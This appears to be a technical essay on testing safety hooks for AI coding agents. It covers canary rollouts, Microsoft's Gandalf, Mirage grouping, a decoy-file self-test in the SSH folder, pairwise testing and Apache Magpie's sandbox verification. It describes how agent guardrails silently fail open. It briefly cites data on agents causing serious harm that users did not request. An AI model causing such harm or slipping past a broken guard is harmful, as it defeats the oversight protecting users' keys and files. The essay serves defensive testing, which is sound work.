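| 99% | All | 1 | 99% |
| 99% | All | 2 | 99.99% |
| 0.1% | All | 1,000 | 63% |
| 0.1% | All | 3,000 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 3,000 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 60,000 | 95% |

The first two rows describe a crash on nearly every machine, like the one CrowdStrike caused when it released its rules to everyone at once. Even a tiny canary release catches such a defect. Catching a rare but obvious failure takes thousands of machines, and catching a rare failure that people usually miss takes tens of thousands.

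The table's figure of 5 percent for the share of failures noticed could be too high for a guard that fails open. If a dangerous attempt occurs once every 200 working days on each machine, only about 5 percent of the broken machines will have one during a ten-day canary. Somebody would have to notice and report every one of those attempts to reach the table's figure.

Anthropic's study with paid testers gives another reason to doubt that users will notice a broken guard. The testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Noticing a broken guard is a different task, but probably a harder one, because a prompt at least shows the user the dangerous command.

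Dana can also use the formula to interpret a canary release with no reported failures. If the release went to 3,000 random machines and she would have heard about any failure, she can be 95 percent confident that the guard fails on fewer than 0.1 percent of machines. Among a million installations, that could still leave up to 1,000 users unprotected. If she would have heard about only one failure in 20, she could see the same result with the guard broken on 2 percent of machines, or 20,000 installations.

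Running a canary for longer helps catch faults that may not appear in the first hour, like the one in idle sessions, but it does little to catch a guard that fails without leaving a trace.

### Why 3,000 similar machines may count as ten

The formula assumes that Dana picks the machines independently and at random. If a company lends her 3,000 laptops with ten standard setups, and the fault depends only on the setup, she has effectively tested ten cases. Even if those ten were chosen at random from all setups in use, the chance that at least one had a fault affecting 0.1 percent of setups would be about 1 percent, not 95 percent. If the fault occurs only under WSL and all the laptops are Macs, the chance is zero.

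People who volunteer to test early versions probably update often and like trying new tools, so their setups may also differ from those at a company that locks down its settings. Crameri, Knežević and colleagues (2007) argue in *Staged Deployment in Mirage, an Integrated Software Upgrade Testing and Distribution System* that such testers seldom cover all the environments an update will reach.

They also surveyed 50 system administrators, who reported problems with 8.6 percent of updates on average. Of these administrators, 48 percent had encountered problems that got past their initial testing. Half had a separate test environment, but only four respondents used the same machine configuration there as in production. The respondents were volunteers from mailing lists and a web forum, so the percentages are rough.

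Mirage, a system that Crameri and colleagues built, groups machines by environment and tests each update on at least one machine from every group before deploying it to the rest.

1. It records which files and environment variables a program uses, and separates settings and libraries from ordinary documents.
2. It computes a short fingerprint of each setting or library, and compares these with the fingerprints from the developer's own machine.
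3. It puts machines with the same differences into one group. For files whose format it can't interpret, it allows a limited number of differences within a group.
4. One or a few representatives from each group test the update. Only when they succeed do the other machines in the group receive it.

If all the machines in a group behave the same way, testing one of them is enough to find a fault. Suppose one of Dana's 720 combinations of system, shell, agent release and folders accounts for 0.1 percent of her users, and the guard always fails there. A canary release to 720 randomly chosen machines has a 51 percent chance of including that combination. A canary release to one machine for each combination is certain to include it, provided that such machines exist and she has listed every factor that affects the guard.

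Crameri and colleagues tested the grouping on 21 Linux setups, using an update to the database program MySQL. The update was known to break setups with an old version of the PHP programming language and to clash with a personal settings file in the user's home folder. When Mirage could interpret all the settings files, it never grouped faulty machines with healthy ones. It also created 12 more groups than this update needed, because it couldn't predict which differences would matter.

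Without a program to interpret MySQL's settings, Mirage put two of the faulty machines in groups with healthy ones, because it could detect that a settings file had changed but not whether the change was a comment or a setting that would break the update. With six installations of Firefox, the same cruder method separated the faulty machines perfectly when it allowed up to four differences within a group, but failed when it allowed six. These small experiments used problems the researchers already knew about, and they suggest that grouping works well only when the developer can say which differences matter.

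Grouping by machine may be too coarse for testing a guardrail. When Cursor ran imported hooks in the wrong shell, the failure depended on whether someone had started the agent from Git Bash, so the hooks could work and fail on the same computer in one day. The working directory also changes between sessions. Dana would therefore need to group sessions as well as machines, or ask each representative to start the agent in several ways.

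She probably has too few users for a large random canary. If she chose 20 users at random, she would have only an 18 percent chance of including anyone affected by a fault that occurs on 1 percent of machines. She would do better to pick 20 people with deliberately different setups, starting with the setups least like her own. Crameri and colleagues suggest a similar order for developers who want to find most of the problems early.

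### How Microsoft decides whether to stop a rollout

A canary release also needs a rule for when to stop it. Someone has to decide whether a few extra errors come from the update or from something else that happened that day. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes how Microsoft automated this decision for Azure, its cloud computing service, where more than 300 updates were in progress on a typical day.

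Azure releases an update to test and canary environments, then a pilot group, then one region after another. During the rollout, Gandalf collects data on crashes, restarts, failed requests and performance, and uses it to evaluate the update.

1. It forecasts the normal number of each kind of fault from the previous 30 days and looks for large departures from the forecast.
2. It checks which updates each affected machine received before the fault. Faults that came before an update count against blaming that update.
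3. It checks whether the fault is concentrated on machines that received the suspected update.
4. It considers how many machines and customers the fault affects, and decides whether to stop the rollout.

Gandalf's fast analysis covers the hour before and after an update and produces a result in about five minutes. Its slower analysis covers 30 days, because some faults take longer to appear. In one example, Gandalf detected a problem more than 32 hours after the update. Such faults usually need a particular action to trigger them, such as opening a certain folder.

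Gandalf caught 155 critical failures over eight months in 2018 in updates to the machines that run customers' programs. Its decisions to stop these updates were right 92.4 percent of the time, and it stopped 99.2 percent of the suspicious ones before they reached general production. Li and colleagues report that it caught 100 percent of the bad updates, by which they mean that none caused a high-impact outage. That figure doesn't count smaller faults that nobody traced to an update.

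For the services that manage those machines, the Gandalf paper reports that Gandalf caught 99.8 percent of bad updates, but the paper's own counts suggest about 95 percent, which is still good. Gandalf raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real problems, so it caught 37 of 39. The 99.8 percent seems to come from counting the two misses against all 1,200 or so updates, most of which had nothing wrong with them.

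People could overrule Gandalf, and in one case they were wrong to. It stopped an update in the canary stage because another component had started to fail. The team responsible for the update said the failures were unrelated and got permission to continue. Gandalf stopped it again in the pilot stage, and this time the team investigated and found their update was the cause. They had a fix ready by the time pilot customers complained.

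Gandalf was weakest when a fault left poor evidence. It missed one problem because the logs were incomplete, and another because the faulty component reported only a general time-out. In a third case, an update accidentally deleted a folder, but nothing failed until a later update tried to use that folder, so Gandalf attributed the failure to the later update.

A guard that never starts would produce nothing for Gandalf to count. A developer who uses a system like this for guardrails has to send it a signal that the guard is working, and treat a missing signal as a fault.

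### Release channels for coding agents

As of early 2026, Claude Code users could choose between two release channels, according to Anthropic's documentation. The `latest` channel delivered each version as soon as it came out. The `stable` channel was usually about a week behind and skipped versions with major regressions. Google's Gemini CLI had nightly, preview and stable releases, and each weekly preview normally became the next week's stable release.

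These channels work a bit like a canary release, but users choose their own group. They protect cautious users only if somebody finds the defect in time. The bug in idle sessions lasted 15 days, so someone exactly a week behind could have received both the bug and its fix a week late, unless Anthropic had spotted it early enough to skip the affected versions.

Anthropic also introduces some settings in stages. In August 2026, it announced that auto mode would become the default for individual and team subscriptions on 14 August. The mode remained optional for large companies and for people who used Claude through cloud providers, to give administrators time to review it. However, a customer's subscription is a poor guide to their shell or folder layout. Defects that depend on large companies' setups would also tend to appear late.

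Dana could maintain two release channels for her guard with very little work. Ten volunteers on different setups could receive each version a week before everyone else. She would have to record which agent versions each guard version ran on, because a canary release that finished before the latest Claude Code update doesn't test the guard against that update.

### What a developer can measure without reading people's work

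Shell commands and file paths can reveal customers' names, unreleased products and sometimes passwords. A developer can detect several kinds of failure without collecting the commands or paths.

| What the machine reports | What it could reveal about the guard | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tool calls the guard should have checked, and number it did check | The guard never started, or started only sometimes | Wrong decisions |
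| Exit codes and time-outs | The guard crashed or ran too slowly | Errors that the script hid |
| Number of actions allowed and blocked | A sudden change after an update | Which decisions were wrong |
| Versions of the guard, agent and operating system | Version skew | Differences in folders or settings |

The first row is the most useful for detecting a silent failure. If a machine reports 400 shell commands and no guard runs, the guard is broken, even if all 400 commands were harmless. The developer doesn't have to wait for the agent to try something dangerous, and can identify nearly every machine where the guard never starts on that machine's first day of use. With detection that good, a random sample of 3,000 machines would again have about a 95 percent chance of exposing a fault that affects 0.1 percent of installations.

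The harness has to do the counting, because a hook that never starts can't log the failure. Anthropic could add this comparison to Claude Code for everyone, while Dana would depend on whatever the harness makes available. Both counts also have to cover the same calls. If only calls named `Bash` were counted, a Windows session that used PowerShell would show no calls and no guard runs, and would look healthy.

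Information about each machine's environment is harder to collect privately. Crameri and colleagues proposed, but hadn't built, a version of Mirage in which each machine works out its own group and sends the developer only a hash, a short code computed from its list of differences. The developer would announce which group tests the update next, and would need to know only the size of each group. This would keep most details on the user's machine. However, the developer could recognise the hash of a setup it had reproduced itself, and a group with one member would single out that machine.

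Finding wrong decisions normally requires seeing the actual commands. Anthropic's August study used only sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. However, people chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. Companies that handle sensitive code are also less likely to share their sessions, so the data may leave out some of the setups where a broken guardrail would do the most damage.

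## How can a guardrail be tested on the machine it has to protect?

A canary release covers only a sample of users' machines, and a count of guard runs can't show whether the guard makes the right decisions. Both gaps shrink if every installation tests its own guard. Omar's installation would then test Dana's guard against his actual folders, shell and agent version before the agent does any real work there. Running tests in the user's environment is called field testing.

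### What researchers have tried

*A Survey of Field-based Testing Techniques*, by Bertolino, Braione and colleagues, reviews 79 studies published between 1989 and 2017 and distinguishes three approaches. Ex-vivo testing takes place in the developer's lab, with data collected from users. Offline testing runs in the user's environment on a separate copy of the program. Online testing uses the program the user is running.

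Of these, only online testing fully suits a guardrail. If Dana replays Omar's requests on her Mac, she leaves out his shell. If she tests a copy of the agent in a temporary folder on his computer, she changes the paths, and the original paths may be what breaks the guardrail. Online testing avoids both problems, but Bertolino and colleagues warn that it can easily interfere with normal work.

Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Software in Production Environments with Data from the Field*, measured what field tests can find, using two Java libraries: JFreeChart, which draws charts, and Apache Commons Lang, a collection of general-purpose functions. They adapted the libraries' existing tests to run on objects that a program creates in ordinary use, instead of on examples the developer made up.

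The adapted tests ran the faulty code for 64 percent of the faults that the original tests had missed, but exposed only 33 percent of the missed faults. They therefore still passed on about half the faults they reached. This is probably because a test can check only general properties when the data isn't known in advance. For example, a test can check that the axis of a prepared chart runs from 1 to 3, but on a user's chart it may only be able to check that the axis has two ends.

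Dana's task is easier in this respect because she can choose the request and therefore knows the right answer, leaving only the environment unknown. But the 33 percent figure is weak evidence of how many guardrail faults she would find, and nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for guardrails.

### A decoy in the SSH folder

Dana's installer creates two text files with nothing important in them. One is in the project, where the agent may edit it. The other, the decoy, is in `.ssh`, where the guard should block any edit. A launcher, a small program that starts the agent, then runs the self-test.

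1. The launcher records the contents of both files and starts a short agent session in the user's project folder, with the user's normal settings.
2. It asks the agent to add a line to the project file and then to the decoy, using the built-in editing tool. The harness handles both requests as it would any others.
3. When the session ends, the launcher reads the two files and the guard's log. It doesn't rely on the model's account of what happened.
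4. If the guard didn't pass, the launcher tells the user before any real work begins.

| Project file | Decoy | Guard's log for the decoy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Unchanged | Refused | The guard works for this request |
| Changed | Changed | No entry | The guard never started, or crashed early |
| Changed | Changed | Allowed | The guard misread the request |
| Changed | Changed | Refused | The harness ignored the refusal |
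| Changed | Unchanged | No entry | Something else stopped the edit, or the model never tried it |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Any | The guard blocks too much, or the agent couldn't edit anything |

If the guard is broken, the worst result is an extra line in a file nobody needs.

The project file is there to catch an agent that can't do anything, since such an agent would leave the decoy alone and appear to pass. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage caused by agents, guarded against a similar problem by adding a check on the number of tools. If its harness had failed to load the list of tools, the agent would have run without any, and the records would have made it look as if it had simply stalled.

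The fifth row matters because Dana also has a deny rule for `.ssh`. If the hook fails, the rule still protects the decoy, so the missing log entry is the only sign of the fault. When the hook works, it refuses the edit before Claude Code reaches the rule, so the rule goes untested. Dana can test the rule by adding a second decoy to `.ssh` and making the script let edits to that one file through, so that only the rule can stop them.

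The installer should also run the self-test once before it installs the guard or the rule. In that run, the edit to the decoy should succeed, perhaps after the user approves a prompt. If it doesn't, something else on the machine is blocking the edit, and a later pass would not show that the guard or rule works. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) recommends this kind of control for any automated check, asking whether the check has been "proven able to fire, in this run, on this host".

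*Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a release test that passed when the program it was testing crashed. The test checked the program's output for anything not on a list of expected items, and the crashed program had printed nothing. The developers now confirm that the test fails on a deliberately broken program.

Dana should run the self-test at installation, after each update of the agent or the guard, and at the start of each session. She could start it from a hook, but that hook won't run if Claude Code has loaded no hooks. A launcher avoids this problem but misses sessions that people start from a code editor. Settings can also change partway through a session. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a hook event for such changes, `ConfigChange`, which Dana could use to recommend a new test.

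### What the decoy catches, and what it misses

The self-test catches faults that affect an ordinary request on the user's machine, such as a space in the project's path, a missing copy of `jq`, a renamed field, backslashes in a Windows path, or a shell greeting that hides the guard's refusal. Dana doesn't have to anticipate these faults, because each one leaves the decoy changed or the log without a refusal.

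A test with one decoy can't cover every route to a protected file. A guard may block access to `.ssh` by its usual name but miss access through a link. The defect in Cursor that caused refusals to be lost appeared when the agent made many calls at once, so a test with two calls would probably have missed it. The agent may also move to another folder after the test, or use a tool that the hook doesn't cover.

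Dana should at least add a second pair of requests for the shell, since a hook can work for file edits but never run for shell commands. The agent would delete one empty file inside the project and try to delete another outside it, giving each file's full name without wildcards. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports broader tests of this kind, with attempts to write to the file that stores the agent's permissions through both the file tools and a sandboxed shell, in every permission mode.

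Calling the hook directly would be faster and wouldn't need a model, but it would bypass the harness, as Dana's unit test does. *Rebuild Dossier* (Fawcett, 2026) gives an example of a guard that worked only in the tests. Fawcett's tool gets an agent to rebuild an existing application, and one of its hooks was supposed to block edits to files that had no tests yet. The paper called this constraint "unbypassable" and reported that, in a simulation, the hook had blocked all six files it should have.

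In October 2026, Fawcett published a correction. The hook that users received had crashed on every call, and the error let the edit continue. Every block reported in the paper came from a different hook in the evaluation software. No released package enforced the rule until 22 September. A decoy test on an installed copy would have exposed the fault on the first run.

### Choosing 20 environments out of 360

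Finding a fault before release is still better, because Dana can fix it once for everybody. Suppose she supports five agent versions, four shells, three operating systems, three types of project path (plain, with a space, or through a link) and two installation methods (in the user's settings or the project's). That makes 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 360 combinations. At five minutes each, testing them all would take 30 hours.

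Pairwise testing takes far fewer runs because it only requires each pair of values from different factors to appear together in at least one run. For example, one run must combine version 3 with Windows, and one must combine Windows with a linked path, but they needn't be the same run.

Testing stops at pairs because most faults don't need more than two values to trigger them. Fögen and Lichter's *A Case Study on Robustness Fault Characteristics for Combinatorial Testing* summarises earlier studies of software failures, including some in medical devices, web software and a NASA data system. In those studies, a single value or a pair of values triggered most of the failures, and none required more than six.

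Dana needs at least 20 runs because five versions and four shells make 20 pairs, and each run tests one pair. The next table shows that 20 runs are enough. Each cell is one run, and "user" or "project" indicates which settings hold the guard. The table assumes that every shell works on every system.

| | Shell A | Shell B | Shell C | Shell D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | macOS, plain, user | Linux, link, project | Windows, space, user | macOS, plain, project |
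| Version 2 | Linux, space, project | Windows, plain, user | macOS, link, project | Linux, space, user |
| Version 3 | Windows, link, user | macOS, space, project | Linux, plain, user | Windows, link, project |
| Version 4 | macOS, plain, project | Linux, link, user | Windows, space, project | macOS, plain, user |
| Version 5 | Linux, space, user | Windows, plain, project | macOS, link, user | Linux, space, project |

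Every row and every column contains all three systems, all three path types and both installation methods, so the table covers every pair that includes a version or a shell. The remaining pairs, such as Linux with a plain path, all appear in the table too.

Pairwise testing can miss a fault that occurs only when three settings have particular values. For example, the table doesn't include version 2 with shell A on Windows, so these runs would miss a fault that occurs only there. There are 60 combinations of version, shell and system, and the runs test 20 of them. Testing every three-way combination would take at least 60 runs.

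Some faults that seem to depend on three values depend on only two. Cursor's fault with imported hooks occurred only on Windows with Git Bash, but Git Bash exists only for Windows, so any run that combined Git Bash with imported hooks would have exposed it.

Some combinations are impossible, such as Git Bash on a Mac. If Dana skips a run that includes one, she loses every other pair that run was meant to test, so she has to replace it with a run that is possible. Faults can have a similar effect. Once one value triggers an error, the other values in that run go untested, which Fögen and Lichter call input masking. If a space in the path stops Dana's hook from starting, she learns nothing else from seven of the 20 runs until she fixes the fault and repeats them.

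Few people would have put `MSYSTEM`, the variable that triggered the Cursor fault, on their list of factors. The self-test doesn't need such a list because it runs on each user's machine with whatever combination of values is set there, including ones Dana has never heard of.

### How an Apache project checks its setup

Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes a deployed system with many of these features. Magpie is an Apache Software Foundation toolkit that helps people maintain software projects with AI agents. Some of that work involves security problems that aren't public yet, so the setup restricts what the agent can read and where it can send data.

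On Linux, Magpie pins the sandbox's components, Bubblewrap and `socat`, and normally waits seven days before adopting a new release of either. It leaves Claude Code unpinned so that users get the latest fixes to permission rules and the sandbox, but it sets a minimum version, and verification fails if the user's copy is older.

Even the pinned programs vary between machines. In November 2026 the pinned version of Bubblewrap was 0.13.1, but Ubuntu 24.04 supplied 0.9.0. Users could build the newer version themselves or accept the older one, and Apache considers both reasonable, so a list of pinned versions does not reliably show what people have installed.

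The verification command has 18 groups of checks and reports problems without fixing them. Some checks only read settings, but others try an action. To test the sandbox, the agent runs a command that checks whether it could read files such as SSH keys, without displaying their contents. Apache warns users never to test a denial by printing a secret, since a broken sandbox would then reveal it.

A missing file can look the same as a blocked one from inside the sandbox, so a failed attempt to read `~/.aws/credentials` may only show that the user has no such file. So Magpie also tries to read a file that the user definitely has and the sandbox should hide, such as the shell's startup file. If it can't find a suitable one, it reports the result as inconclusive and asks the user to check from an ordinary terminal.

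The verification also checks that a sandboxed command can read a file in the project's `.git` folder and write a temporary file in the project. Apache added this test after finding that the `.` setting, meant to allow reads in the working directory, no longer covered that directory once the harness had converted the path at the start of a session. Reading the settings file wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the entry was there. A separate command in Apache Magpie diagnoses other problems the sandbox causes, such as blocked connections to container software.

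Magpie's checks on its warning hooks are weaker. They confirm that the settings name the hooks and that the scripts exist and are executable, so a script that crashed on every call would pass. Magpie's verification also catches a common mistake with another hook, whose full path differs between machines. If somebody copies their settings from a Mac to a Linux computer, the path may not exist there, and the verification flags it.

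Magpie also checks for drift, meaning differences that build up between the installed setup and the current one. It computes a fingerprint of the files that an installation copies. If an upgrade changes those files, the next Magpie task suggests an update. Otherwise, Magpie suggests one once a week. These reminders don't block any work.

Apache tells users to repeat the verification after every Claude Code upgrade, but somebody who waits for the weekly reminder could go days with a denial that no longer works. Dana's launcher can instead compare the agent's version with the last one it tested and run the self-test whenever they differ.

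### Recorded requests and run counts

The self-test covers only the version a user has installed. A contract test lets Dana check her script against all five supported versions whenever she changes it, without starting an agent. Fawcett describes how this works in Pact, a tool for testing web services. The program that uses a service records the requests it makes and the responses it expects, and the service's developers then test the real service against that record.

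Anthropic won't test Claude Code against Dana's record, so she has to check both her script and each new version of Claude Code herself. For each version, she saves one real request from every tool the guard covers, and she runs the script on all the saved requests after each change she makes to it. When a new version appears, she records fresh requests and compares their fields with the old ones to find any that were renamed. Until she has made this comparison, the script protects her users by refusing unknown formats.

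She also needs a separate set of recordings for each agent, because their hook formats differ.

Contract tests can't show that the harness runs the script or acts on its result. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar limit. It tested 237 agent definitions, compiled for seven coding tools, by introducing deliberate violations. The tests ran on the project's own software and, according to the paper, don't measure effectiveness in the field.

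After the self-test, run counts can show whether the guard kept working for the rest of the session. Dana's script can write one line to its log when it starts and another when it reaches a decision. At the end of the session, the launcher compares the number of each with the number of tool calls in the agent's transcript that the guard should have checked. If there were 212 such calls, and the log shows 212 starts but only 209 decisions, three runs crashed or timed out. This comparison comes too late to stop an action, but it can reveal an intermittent fault that the self-test missed.

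Fawcett added a similar counter after realising that a hook left the same trace whether it never ran or ran and found no violation. However, the counter was in a hook that ran after each edit, while the one that crashed was meant to run before. A healthy count from the first hook would presumably not have shown whether the second was running, so every guard needs its own counter.

### What a self-test costs

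Bertolino and colleagues found few experiments that measured how much field testing slows a program down. Apache Magpie reports that an ordinary hook, the one that manages its container software, takes about 10 milliseconds on most shell commands and about half a second on container commands.

A self-test takes longer because the model has to write the requests. If it takes 15 seconds and a user starts ten sessions a day, it adds two and a half minutes of delay a day. Dana could run it whenever the agent version, shell, starting folder or settings change, and at least once a day. This would remove most of the delay, but the guard could go untested for several hours after somebody uninstalled `jq`.

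False alarms are probably a bigger threat, because people learn to ignore them. A test may raise one because the network fails or the model declines to touch anything in `.ssh`. If 100 users each start ten sessions a day and one test in 200 fails for such a reason, there will be five false alarms a day. Repeating a failed test once would reduce that to about one every 40 days, if the causes are independent. But a second attempt could hide a guard that works only some of the time, so the launcher should keep the first result. It should also report "inconclusive" when the model never made the request.

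Privacy is easier to protect with this kind of test than with a canary release, because the results can stay on the user's machine. The model's provider receives the test requests, but they contain little more than the names and locations of the test files. Field-testing research offers little guidance on privacy, since only eight of the 79 studies in Bertolino and colleagues' survey addressed privacy or security.

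The test can have side effects even when the guard works. Its requests would clutter the user's conversation if it ran in the same session, which is one reason to run it in a separate one. The refusals it triggers would also inflate the number of blocked actions, so Dana should label them in the log. Bertolino and colleagues list this kind of labeling among the ways to keep tests separate from normal use.

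A self-test fails most awkwardly when it makes the same mistake as the guard. When Omar runs the agent under WSL, both the guard and the installer take `~` to mean `/home/omar`. The installer puts the decoy in `/home/omar/.ssh`, and the guard refuses the edit. The test passes however often Omar repeats it, but the keys in `C:\Users\omar\.ssh` have no protection.

Dana can reduce this risk by having the installer show the full path of the folder it protects and ask whether the user keeps keys anywhere else. She should also let someone who hasn't read her script decide where the decoys go, preferably someone whose computer is set up like Omar's.
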